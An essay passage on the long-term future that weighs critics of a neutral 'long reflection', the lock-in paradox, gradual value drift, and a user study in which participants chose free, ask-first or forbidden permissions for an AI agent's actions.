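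Critics doubt that a reflection could be neutral. Someone would have to stop impatient groups from acting on their own, and the economist Robin Hanson has objected that this would take something like a world government. The institutions that ran the debate would also influence its outcome by deciding who could speak, what children learned about the options and when the debate ended. MacAskill calls this difficulty the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about shifting burdens applies here too, since a state strong enough to protect culture from AI would have great power over that culture.

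Values can also drift without anyone directing the change. If people lost 0.1% of some value each year and never regained it, they would have about 37% left after a thousand years of reflection, the same share as after 100 tasks that each removed 1%. Perhaps what they lost wouldn't matter, since the purpose of reflecting is to change people's minds. But a person at the end might not be able to tell whether their ancestors had abandoned a value for good reasons or just forgotten it.

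Delay helps only if people decide better when the time comes. Some participants in Yan's study could set rules in advance for whether the agent could take certain kinds of action freely, had to ask first, or could never take them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions that nobody had requested, they approved two-thirds of them, compared with 40% among people who had to approve or deny every action. These participants had kept the right to refuse but usually approved, though a simulated day with an assistant is very different from a debate about the future of humanity.
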